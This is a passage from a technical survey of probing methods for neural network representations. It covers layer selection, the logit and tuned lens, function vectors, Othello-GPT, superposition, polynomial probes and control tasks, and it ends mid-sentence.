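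Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in a larger follow-up, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They trained probes on clean pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and tested them on versions with increasing amounts of blur, snow or noise, so the corruption changed while the labels stayed the same. As the corruption increased, the best layer moved earlier and its advantage over the last layer grew. This shows that shift matters, but it may not show that the last layer loses information about the classes. The probe learned its boundaries on clean pictures, and the corruption may have moved the vectors across them. A probe trained on the corrupted pictures would distinguish between the two possibilities.

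### Choosing a place inside the layer

In the follow-up, Odonnat and colleagues also fitted probes at eight locations inside each block. They tested 15 encoders, with between 22 million and 7 billion weights, on 18 image datasets. A block has an attention part and a feedforward part. The feedforward part expands each vector (to four times its width in the standard design), applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result again. The expanded vector is called the feedforward activation. The table shows averages for the version of each encoder with 307 million weights.

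| Encoder | Accuracy at the last block's output (%) | Gain from the last feedforward activation (points) | Gain from the best location (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| DINOv2 | 78.0 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| DINOv3 | 79.8 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| AIMv2 | 79.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The gains in the last column are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best location for each encoder and collection by its test accuracy, yet most are small. The best location was most often the feedforward activation in the last layer. Across all encoders, always reading that activation recovered 42% of the available gain, while choosing the best layer but reading only block outputs recovered 32%.

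Part of the activation's advantage may come from the probe's greater capacity. The activation is a = φ(W₁x + b₁), where x is the feedforward part's input vector and φ is the nonlinearity. A linear probe on the activation is therefore a nonlinear probe on x, with the encoder as its first layer. It also has about four times as many weights as a probe on the block's output. Replacing W₁ with random numbers of the same scale would show how much of the gain depends on what the encoder learned.

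The gain from the best location was larger on harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This correlation needs careful interpretation because difficulty was measured by the average error at the last block's output, which also limits the possible gain. On a flower dataset, three of the four encoders in the table already scored at least 99.6% at that output, so no other location could improve their scores by more than 0.4 points.

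For language models, the same study found that linear probes at a single location about 60% of the way through the network recovered 86% of the available gain on average. Such probes can compensate for dominant coordinates, so the middle layers' advantage in text does not depend on using cosine similarity. Vision and language models evidently need different default layers, and a test that uses the last block's output for both will penalize the language models' vectors more often.

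### Combining several layers

A probe can also read all the layers and learn which ones to use. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) take two vectors from each layer of a vision transformer: the class token and the average of the patch tokens. A twelve-layer encoder gives 24 vectors. An attentive probe combines them into one, weighting layers as other attentive probes weight patches, so it can use different layers for different images.

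Across 20 image datasets and nine encoders, this probe beat a linear probe on the last layer's class token by 5.54 points on average. It gained most on images unlike the encoder's training data. It relied mainly on late layers for ordinary photographs and drew more on middle layers for specialized images such as satellite images.

The 5.54 points reflect both the additional layers and a stronger readout. With vectors of 768 numbers, the fusion step alone has about 4.7 million weights, compared with 7,690 for a linear probe with ten classes. To separate the two effects, Ciernik and colleagues gave the same kind of probe the last layer, then the middle and last layers, then one layer from each quarter of the network, and then all layers. Accuracy rose as they added layers. It also rose for a plain linear classifier on the concatenated vectors, although that classifier was less stable with many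 layers. Earlier layers therefore contribute information that is either missing from the last layer's two summary vectors or hard to read from them.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Fitting a probe at every layer takes labeled data, and the probe may learn part of the task from the labels. The logit lens avoids both problems. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 as a way to watch a language model's prediction form. It applies the model's own output head to an earlier layer:

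p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_ℓ)),

where Norm is the model's final normalization and W_U is the head's matrix, with one row per token. For ℓ = L, this is simply the model's output. For earlier layers, it gives the prediction that the model would make if all the remaining blocks added nothing.

The formula works at every layer because all the vectors have the same length. That doesn't mean that all layers arrange their contents in the same way. Training requires the vectors of an early layer to suit the next block, and only the last layer has to suit W_U. Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed the tuned lens in 2023, which first applies a learned affine correction to each layer:

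p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)).

Each layer has its own matrix A_ℓ and offset b_ℓ. Fitting them requires only the outputs of the model's last layer, not task labels. When A_ℓ is the identity matrix and b_ℓ is zero, the tuned lens is the logit lens.

In a toy model with a two-word vocabulary and no normalization, the output head has the row (1, 0) for "Paris" and (−1, 0) for "Rome", so it reads only the first coordinate. An early layer stores the answer in the second coordinate, with (0, 2) for a question about France and (0, −2) for a question about Italy. The logit lens therefore gives both words a score of zero for both questions. A tuned lens whose matrix swaps the coordinates turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), which gives "Paris" a probability of 98%. Rescaling and shifting each coordinate separately would fail, because the first coordinate would still be the same for both questions.

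### A reused head and a fitted head in TabPFN-3

TabPFN-3 is a model that fills in a missing column of a table. It takes labeled and unlabeled rows and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without changing its weights. Its output head compares each unlabeled row's vector with those of the labeled rows and scores each class by the total attention weight on that class's labeled rows, much like a soft version of nearest-neighbor classification. All 24 layers produce vectors of the same length, so the head can run on the output of any layer.

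In the preprint *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared this head with linear classifiers fitted separately to each layer. For each of 72 tables, they trained the classifiers on half of the unlabeled rows, using the true labels, and tested them on the other half. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 23 is the last. The bottom row takes the higher of the two scores at each layer.

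| Readout | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 23 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own head | 80.4 | 87.4 | 7.0 |
| Linear classifier fitted to the layer | 82.2 | 85.6 | 3.4 |
| Higher of the two | 82.2 | 87.4 | 5.2 |

The gain from depth has a 95% interval of 5.2 to 8.9 points under the model's own head and 2.1 to 4.8 points under the fitted classifiers. Depth therefore helps under both readouts, but the gain looks twice as large under the model's own head.

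Underestimating layer 2 accounts for only half of the difference. The model's own head scores 1.8 points worse than the fitted classifier at layer 2 and 1.8 points better at layer 23. The head does better at layer 23 because it trained together with the last layer, while the classifier learned from only half of one table's unlabeled rows, so the figure of 3.4 points probably understates the benefit of depth. Each score is a lower limit on the performance possible at that layer, and taking the higher score at each layer gives a gain of 5.2 points.

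The fitted readouts also give different results from one another. Log loss, which takes the model's confidence into account, fell from 0.490 to 0.284 with the model's own head but did not clearly change with the fitted linear classifiers. With small MLP probes, which are nonlinear, it fell by 0.279 from the first layer to the last, and accuracy rose by 4.7 points.

Gong and colleagues also used the model's own head to track individual predictions. For 72% of the rows, the predicted class had stopped changing by layer 9. Some of the other rows may have changed class later because the blocks did further computation, and others because their vectors became easier for the head to read, but the curves alone cannot distinguish these cases.

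### Function vectors

Language models offer a harder test of the logit lens because researchers can change their behavior by adding a vector to a layer. A function vector is a vector that makes a model carry out a task. Researchers compute it by averaging a layer's vectors over prompts that contain worked examples of the task, then subtracting the average over prompts without them. In the preprint *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) expected function vectors to fail wherever the logit lens could not find the answer.

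The study covered 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, on six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. For each of the 72 task-model pairs, Nadaf applied the readouts to prompts without worked examples or added vectors. A lens succeeded if, at its best layer, it ranked the correct token in its top ten for more than 10% of the prompts. The MLP probe also had to beat an identical probe trained on shuffled labels by at least 5 points.

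| Weakest readout that found the answer | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| MLP probe | 5 |
| None of them | 5 |

The preprint lists one combination (first letters on the instruction-tuned Llama) under both the tuned lens and the MLP probe, so the table covers only 71 different combinations.

Steering often worked where the lens failed. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding the function vector for capitals at layer 4 produced the correct answer 88% of the time, while the lens's accuracy was at most 5.6% at any layer. The lens decoded the function vectors themselves as nonsense, with top tokens such as "deo" and "aber".

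A vector can do this because it reaches the output by two routes. The final vector is the sum

h_L = h_ℓ + block_(ℓ+1)(h_ℓ) + … + block_L(h_(L−1)).

Adding v at layer ℓ changes this sum by v itself and by every change v causes in the later blocks. The logit lens measures only v's direct contribution. If v has no direct effect on the logits through W_U, the lens detects nothing, even though v may still affect the later blocks.

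We can show this by adding a third coordinate, for the task, to the Paris and Rome example. A question about France now gives (0, 2, 0) and one about Italy gives (0, −2, 0). A later block multiplies the second coordinate by the third and adds the product to the first, where the head can read it. Normally the third coordinate is zero, so the block changes nothing. Adding v = (0, 0, 1) gives (0, 2, 1) and (0, −2, 1), which the block turns into (2, 2, 1) and (−2, −2, 1), and the head now answers "Paris" and "Rome". Before that block, the lens gives both words a score of zero, with or without v. The vector causes the network to give the answer but doesn't contain it. Nadaf interprets the function vectors in the same way.

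### How much the unread cases prove

The last row of the table is weaker evidence about hidden information than it appears. Nadaf's tuned lens could only rescale and shift single coordinates, and this restricted correction fails in the two-coordinate example. The lens also learned to reproduce the last layer's vectors as a whole, and the largest corrections tended to make the answers harder to read. A lens with a full matrix for each layer might have revealed more.

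Three of the five combinations that no readout solved concern the colors of objects. Ten guesses cover nearly all the common colors. The MLP probe was right for 82% to 88% of the prompts, and the probe with shuffled labels did at least as well, so this measure could not have detected knowledge of colors even if the model had it. The fourth combination concerns synonyms. The probe had to learn its own output layer from fewer than 90 words and was then tested on new words, whose synonyms may never have appeared among its training labels. The fifth, first letters on the base version of Llama, is the clearest unexplained case.

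The scoring rules differ too. A steered answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the generated text, which for most tasks was up to five tokens long. The lens was correct only if it gave one exact token at the first position of the answer. If a model starts with an article or a line break and then names the capital, its answer is correct under the first rule but not the second. After steering on capitals, the lens's accuracy on the base Llama still never exceeded 7.8%. If this figure includes the last layer, where the lens is the model's own output, the difference in scoring must account for much of the gap.

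*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), another single-author preprint, found that the logit lens was a good predictor of how well steering worked. Across 24 simple two-way distinctions tested on five models, the rank correlations between the lens's highest accuracy and the largest steering effect were between 0.86 and 0.91. Across five less uniform kinds of question, from arithmetic to analogies, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant, so the result depends on comparing very similar tasks.

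The two preprints steer with different vectors, which may explain why their results differ. Billa takes the average activation for prompts with one chosen answer, subtracts the average for prompts with other answers, and measures whether steering with the result makes the model more likely to give the chosen answer. This vector points towards a word, which the output head can decode directly, whereas Nadaf's vectors point towards a task and work through the later blocks. Nadaf's vectors were most effective in early layers, while Billa's had an effect on factual questions only in late layers.

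Billa also measured how much the logit lens misses. On questions about capitals and countries, Gemma-2-2B's best layer scored 28% under the logit lens and 100% when a small trained network corrected the vectors before they reached the output head. The model itself answered only 60% correctly, so the network may have learned some of the answers from its training prompts. With a tuned lens, answers appeared two to five layers earlier than with the logit lens, but accuracy was still lower than with the trained network.

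A high logit lens score is good evidence that a layer holds an answer, because the lens has no fitted weights that could learn the answer. A low score shows only that the answer is not yet in a form the output head can decode.

### A case where the head was reliable

Reusing the head is sometimes informative. *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (Asiimwe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with image generators that turn random noise into a picture in one pass, whereas older generators take many small steps that anyone can inspect. In a one-step generator, the head predicts a velocity v, and the picture is x − t·v, where x is the noisy input and t is its noise level. Applying the head after block i and using the same formula gives the picture the generator would produce if it stopped there.

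In the generator FLUX-schnell, these pictures became steadily clearer with depth. To check that the head had not created this pattern, Asiimwe and colleagues trained a separate linear map on the last layer to reproduce the head's predictions, then applied it to all the earlier layers. This map produced nearly the same curve, whereas a random linear map showed almost no progress until the last few blocks.

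This check is weaker than the one on TabPFN-3 because the head and the fitted map were both trained only on the last layer and could underestimate the early layers in the same way. But the claim is also narrower. It concerns when the generator's own picture takes shape, and the generator's head is the natural readout for that. A claim about everything an early layer contains would require maps fitted to each layer.

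### Trends with depth and networks of different depths

How a score changes with depth can also depend on the property. In the single-author preprint *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) asks whether an image encoder's vectors can be transformed as if the picture itself had changed, for example by rotating its hues or blurring it through simulated heat diffusion. This became harder with depth for both changes in all four encoders tested, but at different rates. In ResNet-50, the ratio of the effect visible to the readout to a random baseline fell from 9.40 to 1.14 for hue and from 1.43 to 0.68 for blurring. Sun attributes the decline to the pairing of readout and transformation.

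A layer can be excellent for reading information from a vector but useless for transforming that vector to match a change in the input. Suppose an encoder receives two numbers, u and v, and keeps only the first. A probe can read u perfectly, but if the two numbers were swapped, the encoder would produce v, which can't be worked out from u alone.

All of these trends come from comparing layers within one network, not networks with different numbers of layers. Gong and colleagues trained small table models with three, four and five layers on the same objective, but they report only how many directions the vectors occupied, not how well different readouts could use those vectors. The 15 image encoders in Odonnat and colleagues' follow-up differ in width and training as well as depth. None of these studies varies only the number of layers and then scores each network with both a fixed and a fitted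 readout. That comparison is needed to tell whether extra layers add information or only put it where a fixed readout can use it.

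## Why a trained linear probe can miss encoded information

Unlike cosine similarity and the logit lens, a linear probe can ignore a rogue coordinate or pick up an answer stored in an unexpected direction. A low score from a probe is therefore better evidence of missing information than a low score from either of them, but it isn't proof. The network may store the property along a curve, in different terms from the researcher's labels, or mixed in with more features than the vector has dimensions. The fitting procedure may also miss a good linear readout.

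### Curved codes

The simplest example has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The property to predict is y = x₁x₂, which is +1 when the coordinates agree and −1 when they differ (XOR, with the signs as labels). A linear regression predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Averaged over the four points, y, x₁y and x₂y are all zero, so the mean squared error is

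1 + w₁² + w₂² + b².

Suppose a linear probe is trained by regression to predict y = x₁x₂ from x₁ and x₂, which are independent and have mean zero. Its expected squared error is lowest when every weight is zero. The regression then explains none of the variance in y (R² = 0), and more data can't help. If the researcher adds the product x₁x₂ as a third input, a weight of 1 on it predicts y exactly and R² rises to 1.

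In the preprint *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) encoded two values in 64-dimensional vectors. A linear probe detected whether the values matched with 50.1% accuracy, which is chance level, while a probe that could also multiply pairs of coordinates was always right.

Language models store some properties on a circle. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists work that found this for days of the week and months of the year in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Suppose a model places day k at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), with Monday as day 1. The success of a linear probe then depends on the question:

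- **Which day is it?** A seven-way linear probe can answer perfectly, because each day's vector has its largest dot product with itself.
- **Is it the weekend?** Saturday and Sunday are neighbors on the circle, so one straight line separates them from the other days.
- **Is it Monday, Wednesday or Friday?** A line crosses a circle at most twice, so it can only cut off an unbroken run of days. The best line gets five of the seven days right.
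- **What is the day's number, from 1 to 7?** Linear regression reaches an R² of only 0.66, because day 7 lies next to day 1.

A probe on a real model could do better than this, since the vector has hundreds of other dimensions that may store the same property in another form.

If the digits 0 to 9 were placed in order around a circle, separating odd from even would be harder still, because the label changes ten times in one turn. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most 2d times around a circle, so this would take degree 5. Lee and Kondor tested parity problems of this kind requiring degrees 2 to 8. Probes of the required degree scored 98.5% to 99.5% on new points, while probes one degree lower scored at chance and couldn't fit even the training points.

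The survey also lists other shapes, such as spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition and the onion-like concentric layers in which a recurrent network stored a token's position.

Syntax gives an example where the quantity itself rules out a simple linear readout. The distance between two words in a sentence's parse tree is the number of branches that separate them. It is the same in both directions, but a linear function of the difference h_i − h_j changes sign when the two words trade places, so it can match a symmetric distance only by being zero. The structural probe, a standard tool for this task, therefore learns a matrix B and predicts

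‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² = (h_i − h_j)ᵀBᵀB(h_i − h_j),

which is quadratic in the vectors. Lee and Kondor cite later work that made this probe nonlinear without adding parameters. A version with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which replaces the dot product with a similarity that decays smoothly as two vectors move apart, recovers syntactic distances better than the original. The extra accuracy can't come from a larger number of parameters, although the kernel still lets the probe fit shapes that the original can't.

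### The right property in the wrong terms

Othello-GPT is a small language model trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the eight-layer transformer only on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games, without showing it a board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that opened on square C5, one of four possible opening moves, still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

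To find out whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong for at least 20.4% of squares at every layer. On an untrained network, linear probes were wrong for at least 26.7%, so training seemed to have added little. Small nonlinear networks reduced the error to 1.7% on the trained model but only to 25.4% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

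*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained model but relabeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues (%) | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4 | 25.0 |
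| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4 |

A linear probe beat the nonlinear probes when the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of fixed colors. The new labels suit the model better because it processes both players' moves in the same way.

The original failure is another case of XOR. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc's color is then

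c = m · t,

where +1 means black. If the vectors store m and t in separate directions, a linear probe can read either of them but not their product, while a small nonlinear network can multiply them.

The error rates fit this account. Over the course of a game, 53% of squares are occupied on average, so always answering "empty" is wrong 53% of the time. A readout that identified every occupied square but assigned colors at random would be wrong about 26.5% of the time. The linear color probes did only a few percentage points better, so they probably learned which squares were occupied and little about the colors.

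Both studies also checked that the model uses its record of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the vectors until the output of their nonlinear probe changed to a different color for one square, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues ran the same test by adding a vector in the direction of "mine" or "yours". The predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without any adjustment, 0.12 with Li and colleagues' method, and 0.10 with Nanda and colleagues' method. Some attention heads also attended only to every second move, which a model would need to do to separate its own moves from the opponent's.

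Later work supports the reinterpretation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes recover the board in player-relative terms even from a one-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained larger language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reported further evidence that they represent the board internally.

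A failed linear probe therefore shows only that a property isn't linearly readable under the labels the researcher chose. Nobody can try every set of labels, but two checks would have helped here. The large gap between the linear and nonlinear probes was a sign that the information was present and might have a simpler description. And if Li and colleagues had fitted separate linear probes for Black's and White's turns, each should have succeeded, because color and ownership differ at most by a sign when the player to move is fixed.

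### More features than dimensions

A network can also store more features than its vectors have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a conference paper, write a model's vector as

y = Wz,

where z lists the strength of every feature and each column of W is one feature's direction. If there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many lists z produce the same vector y. Recovering the right one requires an additional assumption, usually that only a few features are active at a time (sparsity). Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish between linear representation, which means that the features add up linearly to form the vector, and linear accessibility, which means that a linear map can get them back.

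Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the difference. Let their directions be 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−1/2, √3/2)
- feature 3: (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each feature has a strength between 0 and 1, and at most two are active at once. We write the resulting vector as (u, v). The probe must determine whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. Suppose that in the training data, feature 1 appears with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 never appear together.

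A linear probe can learn to compute u + v/√3, which equals z₁ − z₃. This readout is perfect on the training data because feature 3 is zero whenever feature 1 is active. But when the two appear together with z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.6, the probe computes 0.3 and wrongly outputs no. If both strengths are uniformly distributed, its accuracy on the new combination is 62.5%, and it misses three quarters of the cases in which the answer is yes.

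The vector still contains the answer. The two active features always lie on either side of the vector, so its angle shows which two they are, and their strengths then follow from two equations with two unknowns. For feature 1, the result is

z₁ = u + |v|/√3, or zero if this is negative.

For the vector in the example, (0.6, −0.52), this gives 0.9. The absolute value makes the readout nonlinear, and no linear probe can replace it.

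With thousands of features, nobody can work through the cases by hand. Sparse coding instead searches, separately for each vector, for the list of strengths h that minimizes

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term requires the features to reproduce the vector. The second penalizes the sum of the absolute strengths, which favors explanations with few active features.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with a million features and 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096. These figures assume that the unknown constant factors in their formulas equal 1. The team's experiments suggest a factor of about 2 for nonlinear recovery, so it would still fit within 4,096 dimensions.

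A test of the argument used artificial vectors with between 50 and 10,000 features and the same question as in the example above. The test set contained combinations of features that were not in the training set. Given the true matrix W, sparse coding answered about 97% of the new cases correctly, regardless of the number of features. When sparse coding had to learn W from the data, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more than 500 features, learning W became too hard and the linear probe did better.

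Researchers built sparse autoencoders to find the features that a language model keeps in superposition. An autoencoder learns one encoder that estimates the feature strengths in a single pass. This is much faster than searching separately for each vector, but less accurate, because the encoder is tuned to the combinations of features in its training data. The loss of accuracy is called the amortization gap. In the experiments, probes on the autoencoders' outputs had no consistent advantage over linear probes on the original vectors, and more training data did not help.

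The published accounts of this failure conflict. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that the amortization gap dominates all other errors, and that searching separately for each vector substantially improves results even with the autoencoder's own dictionary (its estimate of W). In the full text of an updated version, they report instead that the dictionary's directions are substantially wrong, and that replacing the encoder with a separate search does not meaningfully improve recovery. In both versions they conclude that linear probes are insufficient under superposition, but they recommend different repairs. Until someone resolves the conflict, a feature's absence from a sparse autoencoder is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

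The results on real language models are much closer. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe on sparse codes averaged 95.8% across eight text classification datasets, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe on the original vectors and 94.6% for one on a sparse autoencoder. These tests do not include new combinations of features, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text. They show that sparse coding is practical at this scale, but they do not show that linear probes miss much information in real models.

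A calculation suggests why linear probes often work despite superposition. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, a preprint on linear readouts, use a known lower bound on cross-talk, the amount that one feature adds to the readout of another. With F features in d dimensions, the mean squared cross-talk is at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

With three features in two dimensions, the typical cross-talk is half the size of the signal. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, it is only 0.016 times the signal. If 100 features are active at strength 1 and their contributions have random signs, their combined error in the readout is about 0.16. A probe that only decides whether one feature is on (1) or off (0) can use a threshold of 0.5, which is about three standard deviations from either value, so it would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

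Features in real models vary in strength and tend to occur together, so actual errors will be larger. But superposition is a bigger problem for a probe that must measure a feature's exact strength or identify every active feature than for one that detects a single feature. This may partly explain why linear probes did well on images with two objects and badly on images with eighteen.

### When the fitting misses a good linear readout

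A linear probe can fail even when a good linear readout exists. The choice of objective, the regularization and the amount of data can all cause this failure. Poor initialization is not the cause, because the fitting problem is convex.

The objective that the fitting minimizes usually isn't the score that the researcher reports. Suppose the representation is a single number x. Half the examples are negative and have x = 0, a quarter are positive with x = 1, and a quarter are positive with x = 10. A threshold at 0.5 classifies them all correctly. Least-squares regression on the labels −1 and +1 gives

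−0.43 + 0.16x,

which is negative at x = 1, so the probe misclassifies a quarter of the examples. The extreme value of 10 flattens the line. More data of the same kind or a longer optimization would lead to the same answer, because this is the best solution to the problem that the regression was set.

Regularization adds a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. In ridge regression with penalty λ, the fitted weight along each main direction of variation shrinks to a fraction

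s² / (s² + λ)

of its unpenalized value, where s² is the variance of the vectors in that direction. With λ = 0.1, a direction with variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight, and a direction with variance 0.01 keeps 9%. If the network stores the property in the quieter direction, the penalty can hide it. Standardizing the coordinates can therefore change the score of a regularized probe.

A linear probe can also miss encoded information because it overfits a small training set. A linear classifier on 4,096-dimensional vectors can almost always fit 1,000 labeled examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Many weight vectors then achieve a perfect training score, and the one that training selects may do badly on new examples. If the held-out score is still rising as the training set grows, a low score reflects the sample size at least as much as the representation.

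Borobia and colleagues describe a case where a linear readout better than the trained probes was known to exist. They trained small networks that pack F on-or-off features into d dimensions, usually with F = 2d, and recover them with a linear output layer. They then trained affine probes (linear maps plus an offset) on the same vectors that the output layer reads. They tried three kinds of loss and six strengths of regularization, with 8,192 training examples, and chose the best probe on separate validation data. An affine probe with the output layer's weights and an offset of zero would have matched the network's own score exactly.

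The table shows results for networks trained to minimize the fourth power of their errors. The first measure is the largest number of features that can be active at once while the readout still identifies the whole set at least 95% of the time. The last column shows how far the chosen probe scored below the network's own output layer on the validation metric used to select it.

| Dimensions | Network's average lead (active features) | Probe's shortfall on the validation score |
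|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 0.35 | 0.037 |
| 400 | 2.00 | 0.072 |

The chosen probe fell short in all 80 of these networks with at least 100 dimensions, counting a second set of runs with different settings. The output layer would have scored better on the validation data, but the fitting never produced that readout.

The network's output layer does not always beat the fitted probe. The probe won in all 90 cases on untrained networks, whose output layer is a standard formula for inverting the code. Training seems to give the output layer weights that ordinary fitting has trouble finding.

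Borobia and colleagues do not establish why the trained probes fell short. The range of settings they tried may have been too coarse, or the weights that minimize the probes' losses may differ from those that identify the most complete sets, as in the least-squares example. To find out, they propose starting the fit from the network's own output layer. If the weights stay there, the search was too coarse, and if they move away and the score drops, the loss is the cause. The evidence comes from toy networks in a single preprint, which also reports that an error in choosing thresholds distorted an earlier version of the comparison.

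The same check is possible wherever a network has its own readout for the property, such as the output layer of a classifier. If that readout is more accurate than the probe on the same vectors, the probe's score underestimates how much information about the property the vectors encode. The check isn't possible for a property that the network never outputs.

### Polynomial probes

When a linear probe fails, researchers often turn to a small MLP, but its size and shape are arbitrary choices. Lee and Kondor derive a more systematic sequence of probes. They start from the fact that a network's coordinates are partly a matter of convention. Suppose two models give identical scores to every possible output, and each computes them from its last layer with an affine map. If neither model has unused dimensions, their last-layer vectors must be related by

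h′ = Ah + b,

where A is an invertible matrix. A good family of probes should then be able to read the same properties from h′ as from h. Linear probes pass this test, because a linear function of Ah + b is also a linear function of h.

Lee and Kondor also require the family to be shallow, meaning that a finite number of coefficients describes every probe and that any sum or multiple of probes in the family also belongs to it. They prove that the only families of continuous functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some degree (apart from the trivial family that contains only zero). Linear probes are degree 1, and the next family, degree 2, adds all squares and products of coordinates.

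A family with only some of the products would fail the test. For example, the product x₁x₂ becomes (u² − v²)/4 in the new coordinates u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, so a probe restricted to products of different coordinates could no longer represent it. Lee and Kondor kept the 50 most useful terms of a quadratic probe, then changed the coordinates without changing the choice of terms. R² dropped to −18, far worse than always guessing the average.

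Full quadratic probes quickly become too large. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe has 4,097 coefficients and a full quadratic probe has about 8.4 million. Multiplying two linear readouts and adding a third takes only about 12,000. Lee and Kondor call the product a rank-one probe. The color of a disc in Othello-GPT requires such a product, since one readout can show whether the disc belongs to the current player and the other can show whose turn it is.

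One experiment tested whether probe scores reveal subject-verb agreement in Pythia, a family of small language models. For each subject and verb, 30 linear probes scored properties of the word. A second readout then predicted from the pair's 60 scores whether the two words agreed in number. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

| Pythia model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-one |
|---|---|---|---|
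| 70 million weights | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| 160 million weights | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 410 million weights | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The full quadratic readout can represent every rank-one readout but scored lower. It reached at least 0.995 on its training data, so it was overfitting.

The design of the agreement test also determines its result. Two words agree when their grammatical numbers match, so agreement is by definition a product of the two. The experiment shows that the model's vectors contain each word's number, but the subjects and verbs came from different sentences, so the readout did the comparing. Any probe that can learn part of a task itself carries this risk.

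A change of coordinates turns an MLP with a fixed number of hidden units into another MLP of the same size, and the theorem excludes these networks only because the sum of two of them may need more units. It excludes rank-one probes, the version that works best in practice, for the same reason. The argument from identical outputs also applies only to the last layer, and Lee and Kondor note that middle layers may have other symmetries. Despite these limits, a degree-2 probe is a sensible next test after a linear probe, because it covers XOR and distances, and a success shows which products of directions carry the information.

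### Encrypted information

Some information would remain out of reach for every practical probe. Suppose the property is a single bit y, and the network's vector contains a random string r together with the bit

c = y XOR F(r, K).

Here K is a secret 128-bit key, the same for every input, and F is a pseudorandom function from cryptography. Without the key, no efficient procedure can distinguish F's outputs from coin tosses.

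The vector determines y, since y = c XOR F(r, K), and a small circuit with the key built in could compute it. A probe has to learn that circuit from labeled examples. Each example gives the value of F(r, K) for one string r, but if F is secure, no feasible number of these values helps predict the value for a new string. A linear probe, a quadratic probe and a large neural network would then all score at chance on new inputs. Trying every key would take up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts. Nobody has proved that such functions are secure, though modern cryptography assumes they are.

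This is the extreme form of the fitting failure in Borobia and colleagues' experiment, because an accurate and compact readout exists but no practical training procedure can find it. V-information is defined by the best readout in a class, so it would equal the full bit for any class that includes the right circuit, but every estimate from data would be close to zero.

There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce a code like this, but the example shows that failed probes can't prove in general that information is absent, because an untried readout might still decode it. The network itself can use the property only if its later layers can decode it. If they can, a researcher can run those layers, or train the whole network to report the property, without having to learn the decoder from scratch.

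## Checking what a stronger probe has found

Stronger probes are worth trying because an untried readout might always succeed where others failed. But part of a stronger probe's score may come from what it learned from the labels, which can make a network appear to have a capability it lacks. Suppose an encoder copies the pixels of a photograph to its output. A deep network used as a probe on that output could learn to recognize dogs as well as any other image classifier, even though the encoder did none of the recognition. Linear probes can mislead in a similar way, since a wide layer of random features can make a property linearly readable before the network has been trained.

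A researcher therefore has to find out what the same probe can score when the encoder can't have helped.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task that it can solve only by memorizing. For part-of-speech tagging, the researcher draws a random tag for each distinct word and keeps it wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as a verb. The encoder can't have learned these tags, because the researcher invented them. The probe has to recognize the word and remember its tag from the training set. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

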